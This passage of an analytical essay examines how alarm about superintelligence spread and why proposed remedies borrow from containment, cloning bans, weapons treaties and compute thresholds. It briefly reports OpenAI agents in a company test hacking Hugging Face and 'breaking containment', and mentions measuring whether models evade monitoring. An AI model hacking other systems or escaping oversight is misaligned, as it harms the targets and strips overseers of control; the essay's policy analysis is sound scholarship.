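In *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F\*ck AI'?* (2026), Sasha Luccioni, who studies the environmental impact of AI, and the philosopher Travis LaCroix keep the concept of moral panic but reverse part of it. They begin with the word "AI", which they say has no single referent. It can mean a method, a particular model, an app, a network of data centres or an imagined future machine. There is no agreed test for what counts as AI, and the things people call AI share no underlying nature. Speakers switch between meanings without noticing, or without admitting it. Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, has told people who want a sustainable future to "lean into AI". But according to Luccioni and LaCroix, the programs most useful for climate research are mostly small, while the huge language models behind current data-centre construction have little proven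 use for it.

Luccioni and LaCroix also argue that this panic inverts Cohen's model, in which respectable outsiders condemn a weak group. Here, the chief executives and leading scientists of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind warn about their own product while asking for capital, subsidised energy and looser environmental rules so they can build it faster than China. Like other critics of the companies, Luccioni and LaCroix regard the warning as advertising. They also think fear of extinction diverts public frustration from disputes over energy, water, labour and copyright. Stuart Hall and colleagues made a similar argument in *Policing the Crisis* (1978), that British elites had used fear of mugging to direct public frustration away from deeper failures.

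Placards at anti-AI demonstrations show killer robots next to surveillance cameras and figures for the water that chatbots use. Luccioni and LaCroix argue that people who attack all this as a single enemy help make it seem like a single autonomous agent with its own purposes, which is how the companies present it. Luccioni and LaCroix recommend naming particular systems, applying existing laws on negligence and consumer protection, and writing new laws for specific uses.

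Their evidence is headlines, examples of protests, legal definitions and other scholars' work. They did no experiments and took no systematic sample of coverage. Their most persuasive example is the hacking of Hugging Face, which they regard as a corporate security failure that people came to discuss as the behaviour of a rogue agent. The language of the coverage supports them. Even Fox News, in a column ridiculing the panic, wrote that AI bots had "independently engaged in a cyberattack", wording that could easily make a reader forget that a company was running the test.

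The claim about protest is weaker, because nobody has measured the effect. A researcher could test it by showing people pictures of a demonstration and then asking whether they think of AI as one thing with its own aims. Some of the article's examples also count against the claim. Vandals at Mila, an AI institute in Montreal, wrote "BURN THE DATA CENTERS" on its walls, a slogan about physical buildings. Luccioni and LaCroix themselves describe opposition to data centres as a direct response to material problems, and note that it became one of the most bipartisan issues of the midterm elections. That opposition grew while the extinction debate was at its loudest, so the debate can't have diverted much attention from those problems. Hoes and Gilardi also found no such diversion among the public in their experiments, and Gilardi said in a University of Zurich press release that the debate "shouldn't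 be 'either-or'".

A vague word also doesn't have to lead to a vague law. "Drug" covers both aspirin and heroin, so legislators list the substances they mean. The British bill defines superintelligence by what a system could do to the state, and the American bill by how it compares with human thinking. Both definitions may be bad, but neither depends on everything called AI having something in common. Luccioni and LaCroix argue that policy on "AI" in general must fail, and cite President Biden's 2023 executive order, whose reporting rules applied to models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. They say the order was out of date almost at once. If so, that was because the technology overtook a specific threshold, rather than because the word "AI" is vague.

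The inversion is less of a break with the theory than they suggest. As the EBSCO overview explains, Goode and Ben-Yehuda already distinguished panics engineered by elites from those that start with interest groups or the grassroots. An elite that warns about its own product is new, and commentators disagree about why it would do so. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, contrasts AI companies with the cigarette manufacturers who met in New York in December 1953 and decided to respond to evidence of harm by calling for more research. He argues that AI companies instead flood the debate with possible future risks. In the weeks after Coxon's resignation, Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, and Ball, in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, also traced the story of extinction to the industry's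 interests.

But the cigarette manufacturers had good reason to keep quiet, since admitting a danger invites lawsuits and regulation. AI companies run the same risk, and their lobbying record is too mixed to show that they want regulation. Luccioni and LaCroix also overstate the executives' role by calling them the main source of the warnings. Philosophers and campaigners raised the idea before these companies existed, and the September alarm started with someone who had just resigned.

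### Technopanic and the ethics of public argument

Critics who want less regulation also use panic theory. Weiss-Blatt, Thierer and Barkley (2024), in *The AI Technopanic and Its Effects*, define a technopanic as "intense public, political, and academic responses" to new media or technologies. They trace the AI technopanic to a few news stories and argue that each outlet had to outdo the last. In June 2022, a Google engineer announced that a chatbot was sentient. In February 2023, a *New York Times* columnist described how Microsoft's chatbot had tried to break up his marriage. Open letters about extinction followed that spring, and by June the cover of *Time* read "THE END OF HUMANITY".

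They also list signs by which to recognise the technopanic mentality in a piece of writing:

- quasi-religious language about godlike machines or the end times;
- repeated references to films such as *The Terminator*, followed by sympathy for violent action or uprisings to stop the technology;
- calls for sweeping controls, possibly including surveillance of research or military force;
- no mention of what those controls would cost.

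Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote in 2023 that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. The magazine editor Michael Cuenco called for a literal "Butlerian Jihad", rare direct evidence of a policy proposal taken from *Dune*.

Weiss-Blatt and colleagues say that a technopanic can be about a technology with real dangers. Their definition therefore can't separate justified alarm from foolish alarm, because both are intense. It also counts demanding strict regulation as the third sign of panic, which leaves no room for someone to conclude calmly that strict regulation is necessary.

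Other writers argue from history. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) places fear of new technology in a long line of moral panics about new media, including cheap magazines. In CSIS's *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, James Lewis lists failed predictions of famine and overpopulation, and suggests that people learned to imagine technological doom from nuclear weapons, the one invention that could cause it. In *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism* (2026), the political scientist John Mueller recounts a series of mistaken forecasts of war, starting with the fear of chemical weapons after 1918.

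This record is a fair reason for doubt, but the critics choose which cases to include. Lewis cites a pundit who said in 2019 that the next pandemic would kill tens of millions, and compares this with the official Covid-19 count of 7 million deaths. The World Health Organization estimated about 15 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021 alone, so the pundit was roughly right and it was a serious mistake to dismiss the warning as another panic.

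In *Talking existential risk into being*, Salla Westerstrand and colleagues (2024) use the ideas of the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas to criticise the argument that superintelligence could cause human extinction. Habermas distinguished communicative action, in which people try to reach an understanding, from strategic action, in which they try to get their way by other means. A speaker who wants an understanding implicitly claims that the statement is true, that they sincerely believe it, and that it is right to make it in that setting. Westerstrand and colleagues conclude that the extinction argument fails on all three claims.

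On truth, they argue that intelligence and consciousness depend on living among other people in a shared world, and are not simply products of matter that engineers could reproduce. A language model calculates which words are likely to come next, so fluent text is not evidence of understanding. But as Bostrom's paper clip story shows, the argument about losing control doesn't depend on consciousness. A machine that finds a security flaw is dangerous whether or not it understands anything in the philosophers' sense.

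Speakers vary in sincerity. Coxon gave up a job to issue his warning. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed, and then published a plan to keep building AI, as paddo points out in a post. That might be hypocrisy, or Amodei might sincerely believe that someone more reckless would build it otherwise, and Habermas's theory provides no way to tell which.

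The point about rightness is stronger because it concerns who gets a hearing. Before the British government's AI summit in November 2023, 122 civil society organisations complained in an open letter to the prime minister that industry was dominating the debate. This complaint would be reasonable even if the danger were real. But most political campaigns would fail Habermas's tests, including many against AI companies.

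### How warnings grow and shrink

In 1988, Roger Kasperson and colleagues used the term "social amplification of risk" to explain why some hazards that experts consider minor cause enormous public concern, while more serious ones attract little. They suggested that news of a hazard passes through a series of "stations", such as scientists, journalists, officials, campaign groups and friends. At each one, somebody decides what to pass on, and may emphasise it, tone it down or give it a new meaning. People then act on what reaches them, for example by avoiding a product or demanding a law, and these actions have effects far from the original event. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, which caused no immediate deaths, American regulators tightened the rules for the whole nuclear industry and opposition to it grew.

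News of Coxon's resignation passed through many amplifying stations in two days. According to Lambert, Coxon had arranged an exclusive story with the *Wall Street Journal* before posting. Hubinger's support made the warning much harder to dismiss as one person's opinion. Another former researcher, Daniel Kokotajlo, happened to appear on Joe Rogan's podcast the same day, and politicians and television networks followed. Lambert suspects that Coxon also asked campaign groups for help, but thinks nobody expected the result. The platform may also have contributed. *How Do Terms of Service Influence Social Media User Dynamics* (2026), which applies Kasperson's framework to a privacy dispute among users of X, counts X itself as an amplifying station.

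Lambert compares earlier warnings to matches struck on damp ground. By September, the hacking of Hugging Face and an AI solution to a famous problem about fluid flow had made it easier for alarm to spread. Both events showed what AI could do, so an account based only on media technique is incomplete.

The main objection to the theory is that the word "amplification" suggests society has exaggerated the risk, when real dangers become known in the same way. In October 1924, five workers at a refinery in New Jersey died of poisoning from the lead compound that oil companies were adding to petrol. Newspapers called it "loony gas", several cities and states banned it, and sales stopped. A federal committee then found no good grounds for a prohibition, sales resumed, and American drivers went on burning leaded petrol for decades. The newspapers had amplified the risk, but their coverage was closer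 to the truth than the committee's finding.

Kasperson and colleagues recognised that society also plays risks down, as it does with AI. Trump's use of the word "hoax" was one attempt to do so. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) describes a quieter form, in which people talk about AI through vivid comparisons to pandemics and nuclear conflict, while harms that build up through daily use go unnoticed because no single conversation with a chatbot looks dangerous. The framework is better at describing such differences afterwards than at predicting them, because every risk passes through some stations that enlarge it and others that shrink it, so almost any outcome fits.

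### What the coverage contains

Weiss-Blatt and colleagues claim that AI coverage gives most of its attention to existential risk and plays down other risks. Most measurements of the news contradict this claim. *Setting the AI Agenda* (2024) reports that the number of Swedish articles on AI rose sharply after ChatGPT appeared, but articles on short-term risks grew much more than those on long-term risks, and most articles made no central argument about risk. In news from 27 countries, existential risks came fifth out of six categories, well behind risks to society and to legal rights.

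Coverage became more anxious after ChatGPT's launch. Ryazanov and colleagues looked for "frames", meaning types of situation that particular words bring to mind, such as warning somebody or being at risk. Articles with at least one danger-related frame rose from 37.7 to 44.8 per cent of the total, and the share of the warning frame roughly tripled. Many articles referred to "AI risks" or "AI dangers" without saying what these were. Readers might take these phrases to mean extinction, unemployment or cheating in exams, which partly supports Luccioni and LaCroix's complaint about vague language.

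Older news coverage of AI was more positive. A Reuters Institute study of British coverage in 2018 found that nearly 60 per cent of articles about AI covered industry products, initiatives or announcements, and that a third of the sources came from industry, almost twice as many as from universities. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026) summarises Fast and Horvitz's analysis of 30 years of the *New York Times*, which found growing concern about losing control of AI alongside hope for benefits such as better healthcare.

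*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) found that coverage of every category of AI risk except privacy and security varied significantly between countries. Since the technology is much the same everywhere, editors' choices and national politics must explain some of the variation.

Social media discussion is harder to measure, and much of it concerns everyday products. *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse* (2026) describes how people who discuss chatbots online tend to list one consequence after another, from dying websites to disputed history, until they are presenting a single complaint as a threat to society. These users seem to amplify alarm without any journalist or campaigner involved.

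All these studies of the news cover periods before the summer of 2026, so they can't show how far extinction dominated coverage that September. They do suggest that newspapers had not been preparing the public beforehand with regular predictions of doom.

### Cascades and thresholds

Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein proposed a more specific mechanism in 1999, the availability cascade. It relies on the psychological finding that people judge a danger to be more likely when examples come easily to mind. When a few people talk about a danger, others find it easier to imagine and mention it themselves. Some join in because they know little about the subject and take other people's concern as evidence, and some because disagreeing would make them look callous or foolish. People whom Kuran and Sunstein call "availability entrepreneurs" understand this and publicise vivid cases to start a cascade.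 Their leading example was Love Canal, a neighbourhood in New York State built beside buried chemical waste. They thought public alarm there went far beyond what the scientific evidence justified and pushed Congress into passing an expensive clean-up law.

In 1978, the sociologist Mark Granovetter showed why the start of such a process is hard to predict. Granovetter's example was a riot, but the same reasoning applies to alarm. For instance, 100 employees of an AI company might all be privately afraid of superintelligence. Each has a threshold, which is the number of colleagues who must speak out before that person will. One has a threshold of 0, another of 1, and so on up to 99.

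The person with threshold 0 speaks first, which is enough for the person with threshold 1 to speak. Now that two have spoken, the person with threshold 2 joins them, and this continues until all 100 have spoken out. Raising the second person's threshold from 1 to 2 changes the average only from 49.5 to 49.51, but the alarm then ends after the first person speaks, because nobody is willing to be second.

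If *k* people have spoken, then *F*(*k*) people will have spoken by the next round, where *F*(*k*) is the number of people whose threshold is *k* or lower. The alarm stops spreading when *F*(*k*) equals *k*. In the first company, *F*(*k*) is always one more than *k* until everyone has spoken. In the second, *F*(1) is 1, so the alarm stops after one person. The position of the gap matters as much as its size, because raising the threshold of 50 to 51 instead would stop the alarm at 50 people. An outsider who saw one protester in one company and 100 in the other would probably conclude, wrongly, that their employees held very different opinions.

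A comparison from the industry looks similar. When the safety researcher Jan Leike left OpenAI in 2024, his public warning got about a twenty-eighth as many views as Coxon's, by paddo's count. After Coxon spoke out, others at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI did too, and within two days Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) had collected warnings from nine experts. But Granovetter's experiment changed only one threshold, and more than one had changed since 2024, because the models were far more capable and one company's models had broken into another's systems.

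Thresholds also can't be observed directly, so researchers may be tempted to infer them from an outcome and then use them to explain that same outcome. People care who has spoken, not only how many have, and Hubinger probably had more influence than a hundred strangers would have had. Wide reach on social media doesn't prove that a chain reaction took place. Sharad Goel and colleagues analysed about a billion cases of sharing on Twitter for *The Structural Virality of Online Diffusion* (2016) and found that an item's popularity was a poor guide to how it had spread. Some popular items passed from person to person, while others reached most of their audience from one large account.

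Kuran and Sunstein mostly discussed cascades that spread exaggerated fears, but a cascade can also reveal opinions that people already hold. Kuran had used much the same reasoning to explain the revolutions of 1989, when East Europeans who had hidden their dislike of communist rule discovered how many others shared it. Coxon claimed that something similar happens inside AI companies, where executives and senior researchers choose their words to "sound sensible" in the press and express fear in private. Anonymous surveys of the same employees before and after a wave of public warnings could test whether a cascade had revealed their fears or helped to create them. It would have revealed them if private estimates of the danger stayed the same while more employees spoke out, and helped to create them if the estimates rose without any new evidence about AI.

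## Why the remedies take the form of containment, bans and inspection

People alarmed about superintelligence have asked for confined test environments, criminal bans or international inspectors, and most of these remedies are older than the technology. A cascade may explain why the alarm spread in a particular week, but not why people chose these remedies. The sociologists Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell argued in 1983 that organisations facing uncertainty tend to copy others that seem legitimate or successful. Nobody has regulated a superintelligence before, and campaigners, companies and officials have borrowed heavily from earlier efforts to control genetic engineering, cloning, germ warfare and the atomic bomb.

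Copying earlier remedies can be sensible, since similar problems often have similar solutions. Habit better explains the copying only where people keep a borrowed feature that doesn't suit AI.

### Containment and the recombinant DNA dispute

In 1971, the biochemist Paul Berg planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Another biologist asked what would happen if the altered bacteria escaped and infected people, and Berg postponed the experiment. By 1974, new recombinant DNA techniques, which join DNA from different species, had made such work much easier. Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists worldwide to hold off on the experiments that most worried the group, such as giving bacteria new toxin genes or DNA from tumour viruses. Scientists appear to have complied.

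About 140 of them met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast, to decide how the moratorium should end. They sorted experiments by estimated risk and matched each class to a level of containment. For the safest work, ordinary good practice was enough. Riskier work needed safety cabinets, restricted entry and rooms with low air pressure, so that air would flow in, not out. They also wanted experiments to use weakened bacteria that would die outside the laboratory, as a biological barrier. In 1976, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for much of the research in the United States, turned the scheme into rules with four grades of physical containment, P1 to P4.

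Harvard wanted to build a P3 laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. In the summer of 1976 the mayor, Alfred Vellucci, held public hearings and warned that scientists might produce an incurable disease or even a monster like Frankenstein's. The city council halted P3 and P4 work and appointed a review board of local residents, including a nurse, an engineer and a man who ran a heating oil business. After months of hearings, the board recommended allowing the research with precautions somewhat stricter than the NIH's, and the council agreed in February 1977. Cambridge later became one of the world's main centres of biotechnology. Frightened people do not always demand a ban, since these residents chose regulation when they had time, access to experts on both sides and real authority.

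Historians have been less impressed by Asilomar. Susan Wright and Charles Weiner argued that the scientists reduced a broad public question to a technical one about safety. David Baltimore, one of the organisers, opened the meeting by excluding biological weapons and the genetic engineering of people from the discussion. If the only question is how to stop bacteria escaping, molecular biologists are the obvious people to ask, and the public has little say in whether to do the research or who should profit from it. Defenders reply that a wider agenda would have made agreement impossible in four days. Later experiments suggested that the early fears were exaggerated, and the NIH relaxed its rules. That supports the scientists' judgement about safety but doesn't answer Wright and Weiner's complaint about who decided what to discuss.

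In January 2017, the Future of Life Institute deliberately copied the 1975 Asilomar meeting, bringing more than 100 researchers, executives and others to the same conference centre, where they agreed on 23 "Asilomar AI Principles". One principle called for strict safety and control measures on systems designed to improve themselves. The agenda was broader than in 1975, covering human values, an arms race and the sharing of wealth, but most participants again came from the field or its supporters. The meeting also lacked the force of the original because, unlike in 1975, participants hadn't stopped work beforehand and no funding agency was ready to turn their conclusions into conditions for grants.

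Companies have borrowed the graded levels too. In its 2023 safety policy, Anthropic defined "AI Safety Levels" and acknowledged that they were loosely modeled on biosafety levels, which developed from schemes like the NIH's. The vocabulary of containment has also reached the news. Pho (2026) wrote in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that OpenAI's agents "broke containment" when they hacked Hugging Face.

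The comparison with containing bacteria is weakest on the most important points. A superintelligence might understand its confinement better than its keepers do, whereas bacteria don't understand theirs at all. Biologists could also weaken bacteria and then measure how well they survived. Developers can test weaker models, but good behaviour in a weaker model is limited evidence about a much stronger one. Finally, biologists can do most of what they want with a microbe inside a sealed laboratory, whereas an AI system is useful mainly because its output affects the world outside. Tighter confinement therefore leaves less reason to build the system, so containment suits a period of testing better than permanent use.

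### Bans on cloning and biological weapons

The pause letter of March 2023 said society had paused other dangerous technologies before, and a footnote gave human cloning as an example. In February 1997, Scottish scientists announced the birth of Dolly, a sheep cloned from an adult cell. Within weeks President Clinton barred federal money for cloning people, and in January 1998 European states began signing the first binding international ban.

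Britain's experience shows how much a ban depends on its definitions. In November 2001, a judge ruled that the country's embryo law didn't cover clones, because it defined an embryo by fertilisation and cloning involves none. Within three weeks, Parliament made it a crime to place in a woman an embryo created other than by fertilisation. Higher courts later disagreed with the judge, but by then the new law was in force. The law was short and easy to apply because it banned one physical act. Scientists could still clone embryos for research under licence, as long as they didn't use them to start a pregnancy.

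Superintelligence has no equivalent of that act. Developers can't say in advance which training run will produce it, so the British superintelligence bill targets precursors. The history of cloning suggests that governments can agree on the outcome they fear and still fail to agree on restricting the research that might lead to it. France and Germany proposed a worldwide treaty against reproductive cloning in 2001, and almost every government disliked the idea of cloned babies. But the United States and others wanted to ban research cloning as well, while Britain and others refused, and in 2005 the United Nations settled for a non-binding declaration.

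Demand for human cloning was also weaker than demand for superintelligence. Few people wanted to clone a child, and no large industry lost money because of the ban, whereas several of the world's richest companies are trying to build superintelligence.

Biological weapons offer a precedent with higher stakes. In a letter published by the Future of Life Institute in March 2019, health professionals cited medical associations' calls for bans on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons as a reason to oppose autonomous weapons. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, proposes a treaty against superintelligence and cites as models agreements including American and Soviet arms control, the biological and chemical weapons conventions, and the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 agreement to phase out chemicals that damage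 the ozone layer.

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 defines what it bans by purpose. A state may keep dangerous germs in types and quantities that it can justify for peaceful work, such as making vaccines, but not for weapons. The rule therefore covers even germs that nobody had imagined in 1972. A similar rule would help less with superintelligence, because the campaigners worry that a developer with peaceful intentions might lose control of it.

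The Biological Weapons Convention had no inspectors. The Soviet Union helped to draft it and then secretly ran the largest biological weapons programme in history. In 1979, anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Officials blamed bad meat until President Yeltsin admitted the truth in 1992. President Nixon had given up American biological weapons in 1969, partly because officials thought they added little to the country's nuclear arsenal. Advanced AI is harder to give up because many governments expect it to be decisive.

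The Montreal Protocol is the most encouraging of these models. It worked partly because a few companies made the chemicals and could sell substitutes. Campaigners against superintelligence also offer a substitute of a kind. The Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition* presents AI tools that remain under human control as the better way to make people flourish. But unlike refrigerator buyers, who didn't care which gas was inside, AI buyers generally want the most capable system they can get.

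### Inspection and the nuclear model

In June 1946, the financier Bernard Baruch presented the United Nations with an American plan to control atomic energy. An international authority would own or manage every dangerous activity, from uranium mines to reactors, and would license and inspect the rest. No country could veto the punishment of a violator. The United States promised to give up its bombs once the controls worked. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first and controls afterwards, and it objected to losing its veto. Talks were deadlocked by the end of the year, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

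In 2021, the historian Waqar Zaidi and the political scientist Allan Dafoe studied the Baruch Plan as a possible guide to controlling powerful AI. One lesson they rightly drew was that radical ideas about international control can win serious official support when people are frightened enough, although the plan itself failed.

A more modest system survived. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, promotes the peaceful use of nuclear energy and checks that countries don't divert material to weapons. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 made IAEA inspections compulsory for members without nuclear weapons, while five powers kept theirs. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* describes access to nuclear power as compensation for countries that gave up the bomb.

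OpenAI's leaders wrote in May 2023 that the world would probably need "something like an IAEA" for superintelligence, with the authority to inspect systems and require audits. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, welcomed a similar idea the following month. An IAEA for AI appeals to a company partly because the original agency never tried to stop nuclear power, so OpenAI could keep building under a similar body.

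Des Browne, a former British defence secretary, also starts from nuclear weapons but argues for a ban. In RUSI's *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late*, Browne points out that a nuclear weapon is an instrument that cannot improve itself, copy itself or resist being shut down, whereas a superintelligence might do all three. If Browne is right, a treaty that let five governments keep superintelligence would defeat its own purpose, because the danger would come from the system as well as its owner.

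Browne also recalls that before the first atomic test in 1945, some scientists worried that the explosion might set fire to the atmosphere. They calculated that this was extraordinarily unlikely and went ahead. By contrast, Browne says, today's leading AI scientists report that no means of controlling a superintelligence is in sight. The comparison is a fair criticism of going ahead without an answer, but the physicists had a well-tested theory that could provide one. Nobody has such a theory of superintelligence, so scientists can't calculate whether the danger is negligible or high.

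Nuclear inspectors can also track plutonium, which is rare, radioactive and hard to produce. The IAEA treats 8 kilograms as roughly enough for a bomb and designs its checks to detect the loss of that much. Even so, after the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors found that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme, partly at a site they had been visiting regularly. Advanced chips are the closest equivalent in AI, since few companies can make them and large data centres are hard to hide. But chips have many harmless uses, and anyone who obtains a finished model can copy it.

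So far, AI companies have mostly chosen their own inspectors. Browne notes that Britain's AI Security Institute evaluates models only on a voluntary basis. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* announces a plan to embed evaluators from several outside organisations in the company, with access comparable to that of its internal risk teams. They would verify safety practices and report incidents, much as resident inspectors do at American nuclear plants, although those inspectors work for a regulator that can shut a plant down.

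### Precaution and its costs

All these proposals ask governments to act before they have proof of harm. The usual justification is the precautionary principle, which came out of German environmental law in the 1970s. Under the version governments adopted at Rio de Janeiro in 1992, a lack of full scientific certainty does not justify postponing cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. A stronger version puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to take the risk. The October 2025 statement on superintelligence does this by making scientific consensus a condition for lifting its prohibition. Miotti likewise urged governments not to wait for "another warning shot".

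Cass Sunstein, who helped develop the theory of availability cascades, criticized the strong version of the precautionary principle in *Laws of Fear* (2005) because precautions carry risks too. A country that refuses nuclear power may burn more coal, and the smoke will kill people. If governments must avoid every step that might cause serious harm, they are forbidden both to build a reactor and to refuse to build it. Sunstein concluded that the principle seems to give guidance only because people notice some of the risks and overlook the others. A ban on superintelligence might likewise delay cures for diseases, and enforcing it worldwide could require a system for monitoring computers that a bad government could later misuse.

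The main reply is that irreversible losses are a special case. When a mistake can't be corrected, people can't rely on trial and error. Waiting then has extra value, because they may learn something before committing themselves. Sunstein accepts a version of this argument and has defended a narrower principle for catastrophic and irreversible risks.

A simplified calculation shows how the reply works. Count the benefit of a safe superintelligence as 1 and let *C* be the cost of losing control of it. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, put the risk of catastrophe at 15 per cent if states race ahead, and allow *C* to be greater than 1 because the loss would be global and irreversible. Leaving rivals aside, building at once is then worth

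0.85 − 0.15*C*

Now suppose that a delay costs *d* and reveals whether the system would be safe, so that people build it only if it is. Waiting is worth

0.85 − *d*

Waiting is better whenever *d* is less than 0.15*C*. If losing control would be as bad as success would be good, *C* is 1, and a delay is worthwhile if it reduces the benefit by less than 15 per cent. If *C* is 10, building at once is worth −0.65, so giving up the technology altogether would be better.

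The result depends on two numbers that nobody can measure well. Roussel and colleagues base the 15 per cent on surveys of AI researchers, which they acknowledge are very uncertain. In one survey, between 38 and 51 per cent of respondents saw at least a one in ten chance of an extremely bad outcome. Any value of *C* is a judgement about how bad extinction would be. The calculation also depends on people learning what they need to know while they wait. If safety research made no progress during a moratorium, people would bear the loss *d* and still face the same choice. Waiting can also cause irreversible losses, such as the death of a patient whom a delayed medicine would have saved. Extinction still differs from these losses because nobody would be left to correct any other mistake.

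California has tried to make learning the purpose of its law. The Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 (SB 53), the law on safety plans that Anthropic endorsed, also requires developers to report serious incidents. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma", in which acting early may entrench bad policies and acting late may leave people unprotected. It presents SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for later laws. The paper's title also comes from arms control. President Reagan liked to quote the Russian proverb "trust, but verify" when discussing missile treaties with the Soviet Union.

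### The compute threshold

Any such law has to define which models it covers. Nobody knows how to measure directly how close a model is to escaping human control, so legislators have relied instead on the number of computing operations used to train the model. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 set the threshold at 10<sup>26</sup> operations.

The choice had good reasons behind it. Until then, models had mostly become more capable as developers spent more computing on them. A company can also estimate the figure before training begins, with a simple rule:

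operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the pieces of text it learns from. A model with a trillion parameters and 17 trillion tokens of training text would just exceed 10<sup>26</sup>. In 2023, outside estimates put the largest known models below that, so the order targeted the next generation of models and spared small companies and most academics.

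The number soon acquired a life of its own in legislation.

| Measure | Threshold in operations | Main consequence |
|---|---|---|
| US executive order, 2023 | 10<sup>26</sup> | Developers report training plans and safety tests to the government |
| EU AI Act, 2024 | 10<sup>25</sup> | Regulators presume "systemic risk", which developers must assess and reduce |
| California's SB 1047, 2024 (vetoed) | 10<sup>26</sup>, and a training cost above $100 million | Developers adopt safety plans and undergo audits |
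| California's SB 53, 2025 | 10<sup>26</sup> | Developers publish information about their models and report serious incidents |

President Trump revoked the executive order in January 2025, but California used the same figure again eight months later. This is the best evidence here that people copied a feature because it already existed. Reusing the figure is partly defensible, because companies prefer not to work with a different number in every law. But Governor Gavin Newsom had already warned, when he vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, that a law aimed only at the largest models could give people a false sense of security.

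When SB 53 passed, the law firm Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) predicted that cheaper computing and heavy investment could push more models over the law's threshold as time went on. But there had already been a sign of the opposite in March 2025, when the programmer Willison (2025) shared a writer's correction, according to which Anthropic had said that its new model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, was not a 10<sup>26</sup> model and had cost only a few tens of millions of dollars to train.

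On 4 December 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year had used fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reported that some of the models below that figure had set new performance records. Kaplan said this was because better methods now get more ability out of each operation. If those methods cut the computing needed for a given level of ability by two-thirds every year, a model that took 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations would take 10<sup>26</sup> a year later and about 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> the year after. A fixed legal threshold would then let through increasingly capable models every year.

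The news worried people who had planned treaties around counting chips. In *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) called it "really bad news" for agreements that rely on verifying compute, because computers too small for anyone to monitor might soon be enough to train dangerous systems. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that Anthropic's very largest models could still have used more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, which the word "most" allows. If the most dangerous abilities appear first in the largest models, the threshold may still cover them at first and miss only the later imitations that need less compute.

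The effect on SB 53 is also limited for now. The National Law Review explains that the law applies to any developer that has trained at least one model above the compute threshold, so a company remains covered even if its other models are smaller. But it doesn't have to file a special report on those smaller models, and the law wouldn't apply to a newcomer that never crossed the threshold. The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* says the definition should cover developers "who are themselves at the frontier", which describes ability rather than training compute. The legislature expected the two measures to diverge over time. California Agency Reports' *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code* lists recommendations on updating the definitions as due by 1 January 2027 and every year after that.

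Thresholds also cause problems elsewhere in the law. SB 53 counts a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. The hacking of Hugging Face was a small instance of the loss of control people had feared, but Pho reports that the state did not consider it serious enough to meet the law's separate threshold for reporting incidents.

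AI companies are already discussing alternatives to compute as the basis for limits. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that laboratories agree on limits based on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text in the first stage of its training. Each laboratory would promise not to pass a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Kaplan (2026) replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* with Anthropic's own figures, but pointed out that pretraining loss does not measure the effects of the later stage, reinforcement learning, in which a model learns to solve problems and write code.

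The figures that Radar Digital took from Kaplan's article show how large that gap can be. Claude Sonnet 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of ability. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better loss than its o3 but scored much lower, 137 against 149. Comparisons between companies are rough because they measure loss on different text. Kaplan also warned that a limit on loss could push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which has its own safety risks. Economists call this problem Goodhart's law. Once people are judged by a measure, they change their behaviour to suit it, and it becomes a worse measure.

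Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, instead propose tracking what companies use their chips for. In their example, a company that is not slowing down uses 66 per cent of its computing power to make models more capable, and one that is slowing down uses 20 per cent. They admit that companies could cheat the basic version, and estimate that stricter auditing could keep the error to about 6 per cent. Auditors would still have to decide which research makes models more capable, and companies would have a strong incentive to label that research as something else.

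Kaplan prefers to combine several measures: what finished models can do, whether they can evade monitoring, and how much of the work of building new models AI does. Independent evaluators would check them from inside the laboratories. These measures are closer to what people fear than a count of operations is, and they are harder to game. But nobody can be sure how a model will do on Kaplan's tests until it exists, which may be too late for supporters of a ban. A developer can work out before training whether a planned model will exceed 10<sup>26</sup> operations.

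## How alarm reached legislatures, 2024 to 2026

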